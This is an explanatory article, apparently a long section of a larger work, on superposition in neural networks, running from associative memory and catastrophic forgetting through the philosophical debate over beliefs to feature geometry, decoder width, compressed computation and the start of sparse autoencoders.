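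Adding pair 3, with the cue (½, ½, ½, −½) and the answer (−4, 2), changes the totals to 2, 2, −4 and 0 for output 1, and 2, 2, 4 and 2 for output 2. The new cue has a dot product of ½ with each of the other two cues, so it produces (0, 3) instead of (−4, 2). The error of (4, 1) is half of the answer (2, 4) plus half of the answer (6, −2), as the recall formula predicts. Recall of the old pairs also becomes less accurate, because each of their cues also recalls half of the new answer, so cue 1 gives (0, 5) instead of (2, 4) and cue 2 gives (4, −1) instead of (6, −2).

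The pairs share every weight. Before the third pair was added, the weight from input 1 to output 1 was 4, of which 1 came from pair 1 and 3 from pair 2. Setting it to zero changes the recall of pair 1 from (2, 4) to (0, 4), and of pair 2 from (6, −2) to (4, −2). It is also impossible to tell from this two-pair matrix alone which pairs went into it. Two quite different associations would produce the same eight weights: the outer product of (4, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0) added to the outer product of (−2, 3) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

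### How many associations fit

A network with *n* input units can have at most *n* mutually orthogonal cues, so the small network above can have only four. Large networks can use random cues instead, which are nearly orthogonal. Two random cues of 1,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, typically have a dot product about 3% as large as that of a cue with itself. But these small overlaps add up as the number of stored pairs grows.

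In 1969, David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins described a network that stores far more pairs by using sparse patterns and on-off weights. A weight switches on permanently the first time its input and output units are both on in a stored pair. During recall, an output unit turns on only if it has a switched-on weight from every active unit in the cue. The right output units therefore always turn on, and the only possible errors are extra units turning on. These errors become common once about half the weights are on.

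For *N* input units, *N* output units and patterns with *M* units on, storage reaches that point after about 0.69 N²/M² pairs. With 1,024 units on each side and ten on in each pattern, this is about 7,300 pairs, and a typical recall then turns on roughly one extra output unit. At 5,000 pairs, only about one recall in ten turns on an extra unit. These figures assume complete cues and random patterns, and they depend heavily on how few units are on in each pattern. If half the units are on, then after only 20 pairs nearly half of the output units that should stay off turn on.

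In John Hopfield's 1982 network, every unit connects to every other unit, and each stored pattern serves as both cue and answer. Activations are +1 or −1. The weights are again a sum of outer products, here of each pattern with itself, with self-connections set to zero. Given a damaged version of a pattern, the units repeatedly switch to the sign of their weighted input until nothing changes, and ideally the network settles at or very near the original pattern.

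A Hopfield network of *N* units can store about 0.138*N* random patterns if a few wrong units (about 1.6%) are acceptable in recall. If it must recall most patterns without any error, the limit is about *N*/(2 ln *N*). A network of 1,000 units can therefore store about 138 patterns with small errors, or about 72 if most must be recalled perfectly. Beyond 0.138*N*, the network loses nearly all its patterns, old and new. These limits apply when the patterns are independent, each has half the units on, and Hebb's rule sets the weights. If the weights are instead learned by correcting errors, the same network can store up to 2*N* random patterns, but near that limit it tolerates almost no damage to the cues.

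Comparing the numbers of patterns exaggerates the difference between the two designs, because their patterns contain different amounts of information. Specifying which ten of 1,024 units are on takes only about 78 bits, while specifying a random Hopfield pattern of the same length takes 1,024. Later versions of Hopfield's network can store many more patterns, in some cases a number exponential in the number of units that hold the pattern. But they need extra hidden units, and the standard construction uses one for each stored pattern, which is a local code.

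### Damage

Superposed storage spreads the effect of lost weights across all the stored associations. Suppose a linear associator with 1,000 input units stores 50 pairs with orthogonal cues, all cue and target values are +1 or −1, and only the sign of each output matters. If the weights are scaled so that intact outputs are exactly 1 or −1, deleting a random half of the weights shrinks a typical output to 0.5 or −0.5, give or take 0.11. The sign is almost never wrong. Even with 90% of the weights gone, only about 7% of the outputs have the wrong sign. By contrast, deleting half the entries in a list that stores each pair separately would erase half the pairs.

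This gradual decline is often called graceful degradation, and the same arithmetic lets a network cope with an imperfect cue. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a network that classifies animals by their features will probably still recognise a donkey from a slightly wrong input, as long as it is closer to the donkey pattern than to any other. According to the entry, conventional programs can be made similarly robust by building in redundancy. That requires extra copies, whereas the linear associator's robustness comes from spare capacity, since 50 pairs is far below its limit of 1,000.

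### Sudden forgetting

The small network failed on pair 3 even though it had room for all three pairs. Weights of 4, 4, −10 and 6 into output 1, and 1, 1, 4 and 2 into output 2, give the right answer for all three cues. Hebb's rule does not find these weights because it never compares the output with the desired one. The delta rule, which is gradient descent for a network without hidden units, makes this comparison and converges on these weights when the three pairs are presented repeatedly.

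But if the network learns pairs 1 and 2 first and then trains only on pair 3, the delta rule fits pair 3 perfectly and makes recall of the first two pairs worse.

| How pair 3 was added | Cue 1 (should give 2, 4) | Cue 2 (should give 6, −2) | Cue 3 (should give −4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb's rule | 0, 5 | 4, −1 | 0, 3 |
| Delta rule, pair 3 alone | −2, 4.5 | 2, −1.5 | −4, 2 |
| Delta rule, all three pairs in turn | 2, 4 | 6, −2 | −4, 2 |

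Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severely new learning can disrupt old associations in a network with hidden units. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. McCloskey and Cohen first trained a network by backpropagation on the 17 sums of single digits in which one of the numbers is 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums in which one of the numbers is 2. Within one to five passes through the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and after 15 the network got none of the old sums right.

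People forget too, but more slowly. In experiments from 1959, volunteers learned to associate nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", then gradually forgot these pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task modelled on this one, the loss was again abrupt. Roger Ratcliff found the same in networks of different sizes and types. Researchers had long known that new learning disturbs old learning in distributed networks, but McCloskey and Cohen said the effect had sometimes been described as mild or easy to avoid.

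A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain traces of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network often relearned apparently forgotten material very quickly. French notes that later work also found deeper losses. He describes a possible parallel in rats. Those that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had first learned it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them.

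Most early remedies reduced the overlap between patterns, in line with the recall formula. French's method slightly raised the activation of the most active hidden units during training and lowered the rest, which made the hidden patterns sparser. This greatly reduced forgetting, as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. But networks with sparse codes generalised less well to new examples, because the overlap that lets new facts overwrite old ones also lets a network apply what it learned about chimpanzees to gorillas.

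McRae and Hetherington eliminated the problem in a different way, by first training a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Later examples then resembled what the network had already learned, so they required little change to its weights. This works only to the extent that the new examples follow the same regularities.

### Several models in one matrix

In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) took the idea further and stored several complete networks in the same weights. Each task *k* has its own weight matrix Wₖ and a key Cₖ, which is an invertible transformation. The stored matrix is the sum of the transformed matrices, and applying a key retrieves one of them:

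W = W₁C₁⁻¹ + W₂C₂⁻¹ + …

WCₖ = Wₖ + (the sum of WᵢCᵢ⁻¹Cₖ over the other tasks)

In the simplest version, a key is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input to the layer. The program multiplies each input by its number in the key before the inputs reach the weights. Flipping a sign twice restores it, so the matrix that belongs to the key gets its original signs back. The other matrices end up with about half their signs flipped, and their contributions mostly cancel.

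They cancel better when the layer has more inputs. If the weights and inputs are spread evenly, the noise from 49 other models is about √(49/*n*) times the largest output one model's weights could give for that input, where *n* is the number of inputs. That is about 15% for 2,048 inputs and 62% for 128.

Experiments support this. Cheung and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 50 versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, with 1,000 steps on each. Each version applied its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. With 2,048 units per hidden layer, accuracy on the first version was virtually unchanged after training on the other 49. Smaller networks forgot more. At the end of training, accuracy over the last ten versions averaged 97.6% with random sign keys and 61.8% for an ordinary network. Two earlier methods, which protect weights that matter for old tasks,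 had reached 97.0% and 97.2%.

The method requires that the inputs for each task occupy only a small part of the space available to them, as natural images do, and the current task must be known so that the program can apply the right key. Sign keys add only one number per input for each task. General rotations separated the tasks slightly better in a test with 256 units, but storing them takes about as much memory as a separate network for each task.

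### Does superposed storage leave room for beliefs?

Superposed storage also led to a dispute about the mind. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, then people have no beliefs. They did not claim that human memory does work this way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

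1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content, that cause other beliefs and behaviour.
2. In some networks, no separate part or state represents any particular proposition.
3. In such a network, it therefore makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition helped to produce a given output and another did not.
4. So if these networks are the best models of human memory, nothing in human memory is a belief in the ordinary sense.

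Ramsey and colleagues support premise 1 with two examples. In the first, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In the second, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether one belief, the other, or both led him to that conclusion.

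Premise 2 applies only to networks with widely distributed storage, whose hidden units don't stand for anything in particular. Step 4 also requires the network to be a theory of memory itself. If it only described the hardware on which a more conventional memory runs, it would not compete with common sense.

Even a badly mistaken theory can be about real things, as Ptolemy's theory of the planets was. Ramsey and colleagues think that beliefs would instead turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that chemists once took heat to be, because nothing in the new theory resembles beliefs closely enough. They admit that this is a judgement call.

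To illustrate premise 2, Ramsey and colleagues trained two small networks, each with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Network A learned to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Network B learned the same 16 and one more, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no one difference corresponded to the extra proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that the networks that could store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a psychological law could refer to.

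The differences between networks A and B show the effect of the 17th proposition only if both started from the same weights, because two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights would also have differed.

The experimenters' input code also makes the task unusually easy. Eight of the input units encode the animal and the other eight encode the property. Fur, paws, fleas and legs each turn on at least four of the property units, while scales, fins and gills each turn on two and eggs three. A network can therefore judge all 17 propositions correctly, without storing any of them separately, by answering "true" for dogs and cats when at least four property units are on, and for fish when fewer than four are. This rule, another case of exclusive-or, also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", two propositions that Network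 A judged correctly without having seen them in training. If A learned something like this rule, we would expect no part of it to stand for a single fact.

Some critics, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, doubted that such networks could grow to hold thousands of propositions. Language models have since shown that they can. The doubt did not affect the argument made by Ramsey and colleagues, who claimed only that *if* memory works this way, there are no beliefs.

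### Separate effects without separate parts

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts premise 2 for many networks but denies that step 3 follows from it. Step 3 would follow only if a representation had to be a separate part to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues never argued for that. Egan compares representations to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which in genetics is a distinct cause of the disease, even though the complicated structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry.

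The linear associator is evidence for her view. Before pair 3 was added, both pairs were spread over all eight weights. Yet with cue 1, pair 2 contributes nothing to the output, because its answer is multiplied by a dot product of zero. With cue 3, each pair contributes half its answer. So it does make sense to ask which stored pair was active, and each pair's contribution can be given as a number. Subtracting the outer product of pair 1 from the matrix also removes that pair and leaves pair 2 unchanged, much as Henry forgets about the keys and nothing else.

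Ramsey and colleagues could reply that this division relies on knowing which pairs someone stored, since other sets of pairs can sum to the same matrix. The division also requires a linear network. In a network with non-linear hidden units, the effects of different training examples don't simply add up, so there may be no unique way to attribute the weights to individual examples.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, presented a network of their own as a counterexample to the assumption that activating the units and connections that encode one representation must also activate every other representation they encode. According to Egan, their network allows a single representation to be added or deleted even though it is stored in a distributed way. Ramsey answered that the parts of the network with separate effects were not truly distributed. By that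 standard, it is hard to see what could count as a counterexample, because any separate effect can be taken as a sign that the storage was not fully distributed.

### Looking for beliefs in the activations

Other critics looked for separate beliefs in the hidden activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have activations of 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12, and each proposition produces its own point in the four-dimensional space of possible activations. Ramsey and colleagues replied that activations are too brief to be beliefs. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but few were thinking about it a minute ago. A network also has only one pattern of hidden activations at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs at once.

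The critics then proposed that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the right pattern when queried. Dispositions do last, but Ramsey and colleagues objected that they are not separate causes. The same weights underlie all of them, so nothing distinguishes a case in which Clouseau's disposition about the hotel had an effect from one in which it had none.

The philosopher Andy Clark argued that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for common structure at the wrong level. Two networks whose weights have nothing obvious in common can still organise their activations in the same way. His example was NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. Training it from different random starting weights produced different final weights, yet when researchers grouped the hidden activations by similarity, they found much the same hierarchy each time, with vowels separate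 from consonants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports similar results for networks that predict the next word of a sentence.

Grouping activations is a good answer to the claim that networks with the same knowledge have nothing in common. It is less helpful with the Clouseau example, because it shows how a network sorts its inputs but not which of its stored facts led to a particular output. Stich (1994) raises a further difficulty in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*. If a pattern of hidden activations represents something, when in training does it begin to do so, and what would it take for it to misrepresent? He complains that Clark never explains what he means by "represent".

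Clark also proposed a test for whether a belief caused an action, which Stich describes and criticises in *Do True Believers Exist?*. The belief was a cause if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would not have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but would have called without the belief that cats have fur. The test does not require each belief to have its own part of the network. Stich replies that the test fails when a second belief could have led to the same result. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly find that the belief about the train was not the cause.

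The same problem affects ablation, where another component can take over from the one that was removed. Separate causes can exist even when removing a component fails to identify them. In the linear associator, for instance, one can calculate what each pair contributes to an output without removing anything.

Stich came to doubt the final step of the argument for a different reason. In his reply to Clark, he points out that even if much of the common-sense view of beliefs is wrong, it does not follow that beliefs do not exist. Drawing that conclusion would require a theory of how wrong people can be about a thing and still refer to it, and he no longer thought there was a correct theory for such cases. He suspected that the claim that beliefs do not exist is neither true nor false. In his 1994 review, he also questioned how philosophers, himself included, had defended claims like premise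 1. They had tried to settle by reflection alone what ordinary people take beliefs to be, a question only experiments could answer.

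## Storing more features than there are dimensions

A layer's activations can be as crowded as its weights because features can have overlapping directions. A layer of 100 units can represent 1,000 features, as long as only a few are present at once. Olah uses "superposition" in this narrower sense.

### Overlap and recovery

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions. In their model, too, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. A set of features is in superposition if:

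1. the direction of every feature has a non-zero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. a single decoder, meaning any procedure that computes feature values from the activations, recovers every feature to within a chosen tolerance.

They measure recovery by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the feature's average.

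The first condition is about directions, not neurons, so polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. In the two-neuron code with "French" along (1, 1) and "dog" along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions have a dot product of zero. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating such a code by 45 degrees aligns each feature with its own neuron, and rotating it back makes both neurons polysemantic again. Neither rotation changes the dot products between directions or loses information.

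Directions can also overlap when there are enough dimensions to keep them separate. In a plane, (1, 0) and (1, 1) overlap, yet a later layer can recover both features exactly by using the weights (1, −1) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore distinguishes the direction that represents a feature from the direction that reads it out. Interference arises when the readout direction of one feature overlaps with the representation of another. If there are more features than dimensions, no choice of readout directions can remove all of these overlaps.

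### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which stores two features in a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The layer stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂, so the two features have opposite directions. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

With *p* = 0.05, about 9,025 of every 10,000 inputs have neither feature, 950 have exactly one, and 25 have both. The decoder is right except on those 25, where h is 0 and it reports that both features are absent. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore *p*², and since the variance is *p*(1 − *p*),

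R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.05 this is about 0.947, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder can only scale h and add a constant. Half the variance of h comes from each feature, so the best linear estimate of either one has an R² of exactly ½, however rare the features are. The total error over both features is then *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0475. A layer that stored only the first feature and used the average as its estimate of the second would have the same error. With the ReLU, the total error is 2*p*², or 0.005, so the overlap is worthwhile here only because the decoder is non-linear. A poor score from a linear regression probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

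Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a dot product of −½. When one feature has a positive value *t* and the others are 0, the three readouts are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and the ReLU turns the negative ones into 0, so recovery is exact. If two features are both 1, the decoder's output still shows which two are present but gives each the value ½. If all three are equal, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is present, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

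*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the failure with colours, using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with the values (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with the values (1, ⅔, ⅔) map to the same point, because adding equal amounts of all three colours does not move the point. If at most two of the three may be present, each point in the plane represents only one colour, but the code cannot represent salmon or white.

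### How far apart directions can be

In larger layers the overlaps can be much smaller. If *n* directions of length 1 share a space of *d* dimensions, with *n* greater than *d*, the Welch bound gives the least possible size of the largest overlap:

max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, the lower bound on the largest overlap is ½, which the 120-degree arrangement attains. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is √(900/99,900), or about 0.095, so at least one pair of directions must be about 5.4 degrees or more away from a right angle. The bound hardly depends on the number of features once there are many, and it can never exceed 1/√*d*, here 0.1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a code attains the bound only if all pairs overlap equally, apart from sign, and the directions cover the space evenly. Random directions do worse, because although a typical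 overlap among 1,000 of them in 100 dimensions is also about 0.1, the largest is about 0.45.

If a code meets the bound and a later layer reads each feature along its own direction, one active feature with the value 1 adds or subtracts 0.095 in the readout of every other feature. With ten active features, contributions of random sign mostly cancel and leave an error of around 0.3. But if all ten have the same sign, they add up to 0.95, which can make an inactive feature look almost fully active.

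### The toy autoencoder

None of this says whether training produces such codes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this on small networks, using artificial data whose features they had specified themselves. Each input is a list of *n* feature values. A value is 0 with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list *x* into *d* numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

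h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of W is the direction of feature *i*, and the decoder reads the feature along that same direction. The loss is the squared error weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature, summed over features and inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The researchers varied the sparsity, the importances, the numbers of features and dimensions, and whether features tended to occur together.

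With five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on sparsity. When no feature was ever absent, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features and five dimensions, or 80 features and 20 dimensions, behaved similarly. A version without the ReLU always kept exactly as many features as it had dimensions.

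The loss on inputs with a single active feature explains most of this. If that feature has the value 1, the loss summed over the possible choices of feature is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first part falls when the network represents a feature, and the second is the cost of interference. A negative dot product costs nothing as long as the bias isn't positive, because the ReLU removes it. Without the ReLU, it would cost as much as a positive one. The rarer the features, the more of the non-empty inputs have only one of them, and the less the remaining collisions matter.

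In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive dot product of 0.31. The ReLU alone does not remove the resulting interference, but a negative bias can. For example, with directions of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature with the value 1 comes back as 1 and its neighbours as 0. The bias also shrinks weak signals, so a value of 0.5 comes back as only 0.28.

The switch from dropping a feature to overlapping it is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues mapped it with two features and one dimension, training ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance. They also calculated the losses of the candidate solutions directly. A simplified calculation with on-off features shows why there is a jump. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second a smaller importance *I*. Dropping the second feature costs *Ip*, and storing the two in opposite directions costs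 (1 + *I*)*p*². Overlap is therefore cheaper when

p < I/(1 + I)

The threshold is 50% for equally important features, and about 9% if the second is a tenth as important. The two solutions have weights (1, 0) and (1, −1), and no weights in between are useful, so the best solution changes suddenly as *p* crosses the threshold.

To see how features share dimensions, the researchers defined the dimensionality of a feature:

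Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature scores 1 if it has a dimension to itself and ½ if it shares one with a feature pointing the opposite way. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, including ¾ (a tetrahedron), ⅔ (a triangle), ½ and ⅖ (a pentagon). The researchers thought this geometry might be partly a quirk of their model, and said it was very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

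Other toy models support that caution. Shi and colleagues describe one by Scherlis and colleagues, with a quadratic activation function, in which features share dimensions only if their values have a kurtosis (a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare, large values) above 3. An on-off feature meets this condition if it is on in less than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%. The favoured arrangement in this model is often one large block of overlapping features instead of many small polygons.

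Real features also tend to occur together, and then interference can help. If "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together, a linear decoder could recover both perfectly from a single dimension. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder to reconstruct which of 10,000 words occur in passages from Wikipedia, and found a milder form of this effect, in which the presence of "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". They call superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature well enough, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder can, as with the two opposite features above.

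### How much width a decoder needs

The number of dimensions a layer needs depends mainly on the decoder and on *k*, the largest number of features active at once, and only logarithmically on *n*, the total number of features.

Garg and colleagues consider a linear decoder that must recover each of *n* features with an error below ε, for every possible set of *k* active features with values between −1 and 1. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/*k*, the total interference stays below ε even when all of it has the same sign. For a fixed ε, random directions can meet this requirement in on the order of *k*² log *n* dimensions. Choosing the directions more carefully can't reduce the number of dimensions much, because the researchers also proved that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*). With fewer dimensions, every large enough group of features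 contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*. There are then so many such pairs that some feature must be in at least 2*k* of them, and at least *k* of the other features in those pairs interfere with it in the same direction. An input that activates those *k* features together pushes the decoder's error on that feature above ε.

Much less width is enough if the decoder only has to succeed on typical inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, chose random directions for the features and asked how often a linear decoder fails on a given set of *k* active features. The interference then grows like a random walk, in proportion to √*k* instead of *k*, and a width of order *k* log *n* is enough.

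A sparse decoder relies on few features being active. One standard method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, this recovers any set of *k* active features out of *n* exactly when the width is on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*).

The table applies these results to a million features, ten of them active, with an allowed error of 0.5. The two figures for linear decoders come from the explicit formulas in the proofs and are sufficient widths, not minimum ones.

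| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Width grows as | A million features, ten active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every set of *k* features | k² log n | About 22,000 |
| Linear | A given set, with at most a 1% chance of failure | k log n | About 1,500 |
| Sparse | Every set of *k* features | k log(n/k) | About 115, times a constant |

With 20 active features instead of ten, the first figure quadruples and the second doubles.

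Garg and colleagues also showed that adding a bias and a non-linear activation function to the linear decoder doesn't greatly reduce the width it needs. In the two-feature example, the ReLU made the code work only when the features weren't both present. That isn't enough for a decoder that has to handle every pair, however rarely the two features occur together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues likewise found that a decoder with a ReLU can identify up to about *d*/log *n* active features with high probability if they are random, but only on the order of √*d* if it must handle every combination.

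The second row of the table is probably the most relevant to neural networks. A single neuron in the next layer can't run basis pursuit, though several layers together might do something similar. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement step-by-step sparse decoding, which would let them pack features more densely than a linear decoder can read.

### Computing with overlapping features

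A network also has to compute new features from old ones, for example "written in French and mentions a dog". Adler and Shavit proved that computing features takes far more width than storing them in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). Their main example is a network that receives on-off features and must compute a given list of ANDs, each on when two particular inputs are both on. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

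The lower bound comes from counting. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 inputs, so there are about 2 to the power of 189,000 ordered lists of 10,000 pairwise ANDs. A network design that can compute any of these lists needs a different setting of its weights for each one, so the weights must have at least about 189,000 bits in total. A single layer that connects *d* units to *d* units with eight-bit weights has 8*d*² bits, so *d* must be at least about 154. In general, if the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed, computing *F* features takes a width of at least the order of √(*F* log *F*). Storing *F* features takes a width of only the order of log *F* if a few are active at a time. Going from 10,000 features to 100 million therefore doubles the width needed to store them but multiplies the minimum width needed to compute them by about 140.

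Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, with a width on the order of √*F* log *F*. In the simplest case, each AND gets a small random set of units. Both of its inputs connect to every unit in the set with weight 1, and the units have a bias of −1, so they stay off unless both inputs are on. The next step averages over the set, which dilutes the effect of other ANDs that share a few of its units, and a threshold removes what is left. This removes the errors completely, so they don't build up when such layers are stacked. Inputs that take part in many ANDs need a different scheme. The construction assumes that at most two inputs are on, and its width grows exponentially if more are allowed.

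The lower bound applies to designs that can compute any list of ANDs, and a network built for one fixed task can be smaller. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that a layer can compute all pairwise ANDs of its inputs with a width that grows as the square root of the number of inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because the layer computes every pair, its weights don't have to encode which ANDs to compute. These results describe behaviour at very large sizes, and the logarithmic factors can be enormous. Shi and colleagues point out that for inputs not in superposition, the width in Hänni and colleagues' paper grows as the eighth power of a logarithm, which is already about 25 billion for a million inputs.

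*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two constructions for computations with many layers. With the method of Hänni and colleagues, a network of width *d* can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5. With Adler and Shavit's method, which applies a threshold after every stage, the circuit's width can be nearly *d*².

Hänni and colleagues also found that a suitable random layer makes all pairwise ANDs of its inputs readable to a linear decoder. A probe for "French and mentions a dog" could therefore succeed even on an untrained layer that receives the two as separate features.

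### Do trained networks compute this way?

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons. Computing each feature separately would require two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the features were sparse, the network shared its neurons among them. In one arrangement, a neuron that computed one feature also excited the output for another, and a second neuron suppressed that unwanted effect.

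Shi and colleagues review a later series of experiments that shows how easily such a result can mislead. The experiments concern "compressed computation", which means computing more functions than there are hidden neurons, with or without superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a related model, notes that it is hard to tell from the earlier toy models whether superposition is involved, because their hidden layers are narrower than their inputs.

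Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. But their network also had a residual connection, which passed its input to its output through a fixed random code. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that this changed the task. In effect, the network had to produce

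y = ReLU(f) + Mf

where the matrix M mixes the features slightly. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network that had already learned the mixed task. The network had apparently gained its advantage by fitting the mixing term. Their curves come from single training runs, though, and a hand-built solution based on this idea reproduced the general pattern but not the full advantage.

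Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. With exponents from 2.5 to 8 instead of 2, it spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features, with little variation across ten random seeds. To see why the exponent can matter, suppose one solution has an error of 1 on 50 features and none on the rest, while another has an error of 0.75 on all 100. The first has the lower total loss with squared error (50 against 56), but the second has the lower total with the fourth power (32 against 50).

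With the fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network computed with a distributed code, although its outputs were too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The original evidence for compressed computation looks weak, but trained networks can compute with overlapping features if the loss heavily penalizes dropping any of them. Language models aren't trained on a fourth-power loss, and these experiments don't settle which solution those models learn.

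### Superposition and scaling laws

As language models grow, their loss falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference explains part of this pattern. They trained a toy model similar to the autoencoder above and varied its width and degree of superposition.

With weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features, and its loss reflects the total frequency of those it leaves out. The loss then follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. With strong superposition, the model represents all the features, and the remaining loss comes from their overlaps. The average squared overlap of random directions in *d* dimensions is 1/*d*, so the loss should fall as 1/*d* for a wide range of feature frequencies. If a few features are much more common than the rest, the exponent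 changes.

Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with openly available language models, treating each token as a feature. Shi and colleagues report that Liu's team fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. With the fitted exponent, doubling the width would divide the loss by about 1.9 instead of 2. The directions for tokens in the models' output layers also overlapped as the theory assumes.

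That agreement supports the proposal but doesn't establish the mechanism, since other causes could produce a similar exponent and the overlap measurements cover only the output layer. A stronger test would change the interference while keeping model size fixed. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* cites an experiment of this kind by Kong and colleagues (2025), in which models with the same number of weights performed better when their features interfered less.

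## Recovering features spread over many neurons

Researchers chose the features in the toy networks, so they could check how a network stored each one, but nobody knows the features of a trained language model in advance. A probe can test for a property that a researcher has already thought of, but finding the others requires a method that works without labels. The most common such method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, it builds directly on decades of work on sparse coding.

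### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the basic version. The researchers run a model on a large amount of text and collect the activation vectors *x* at one layer. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes one number for each of *F* hidden units:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

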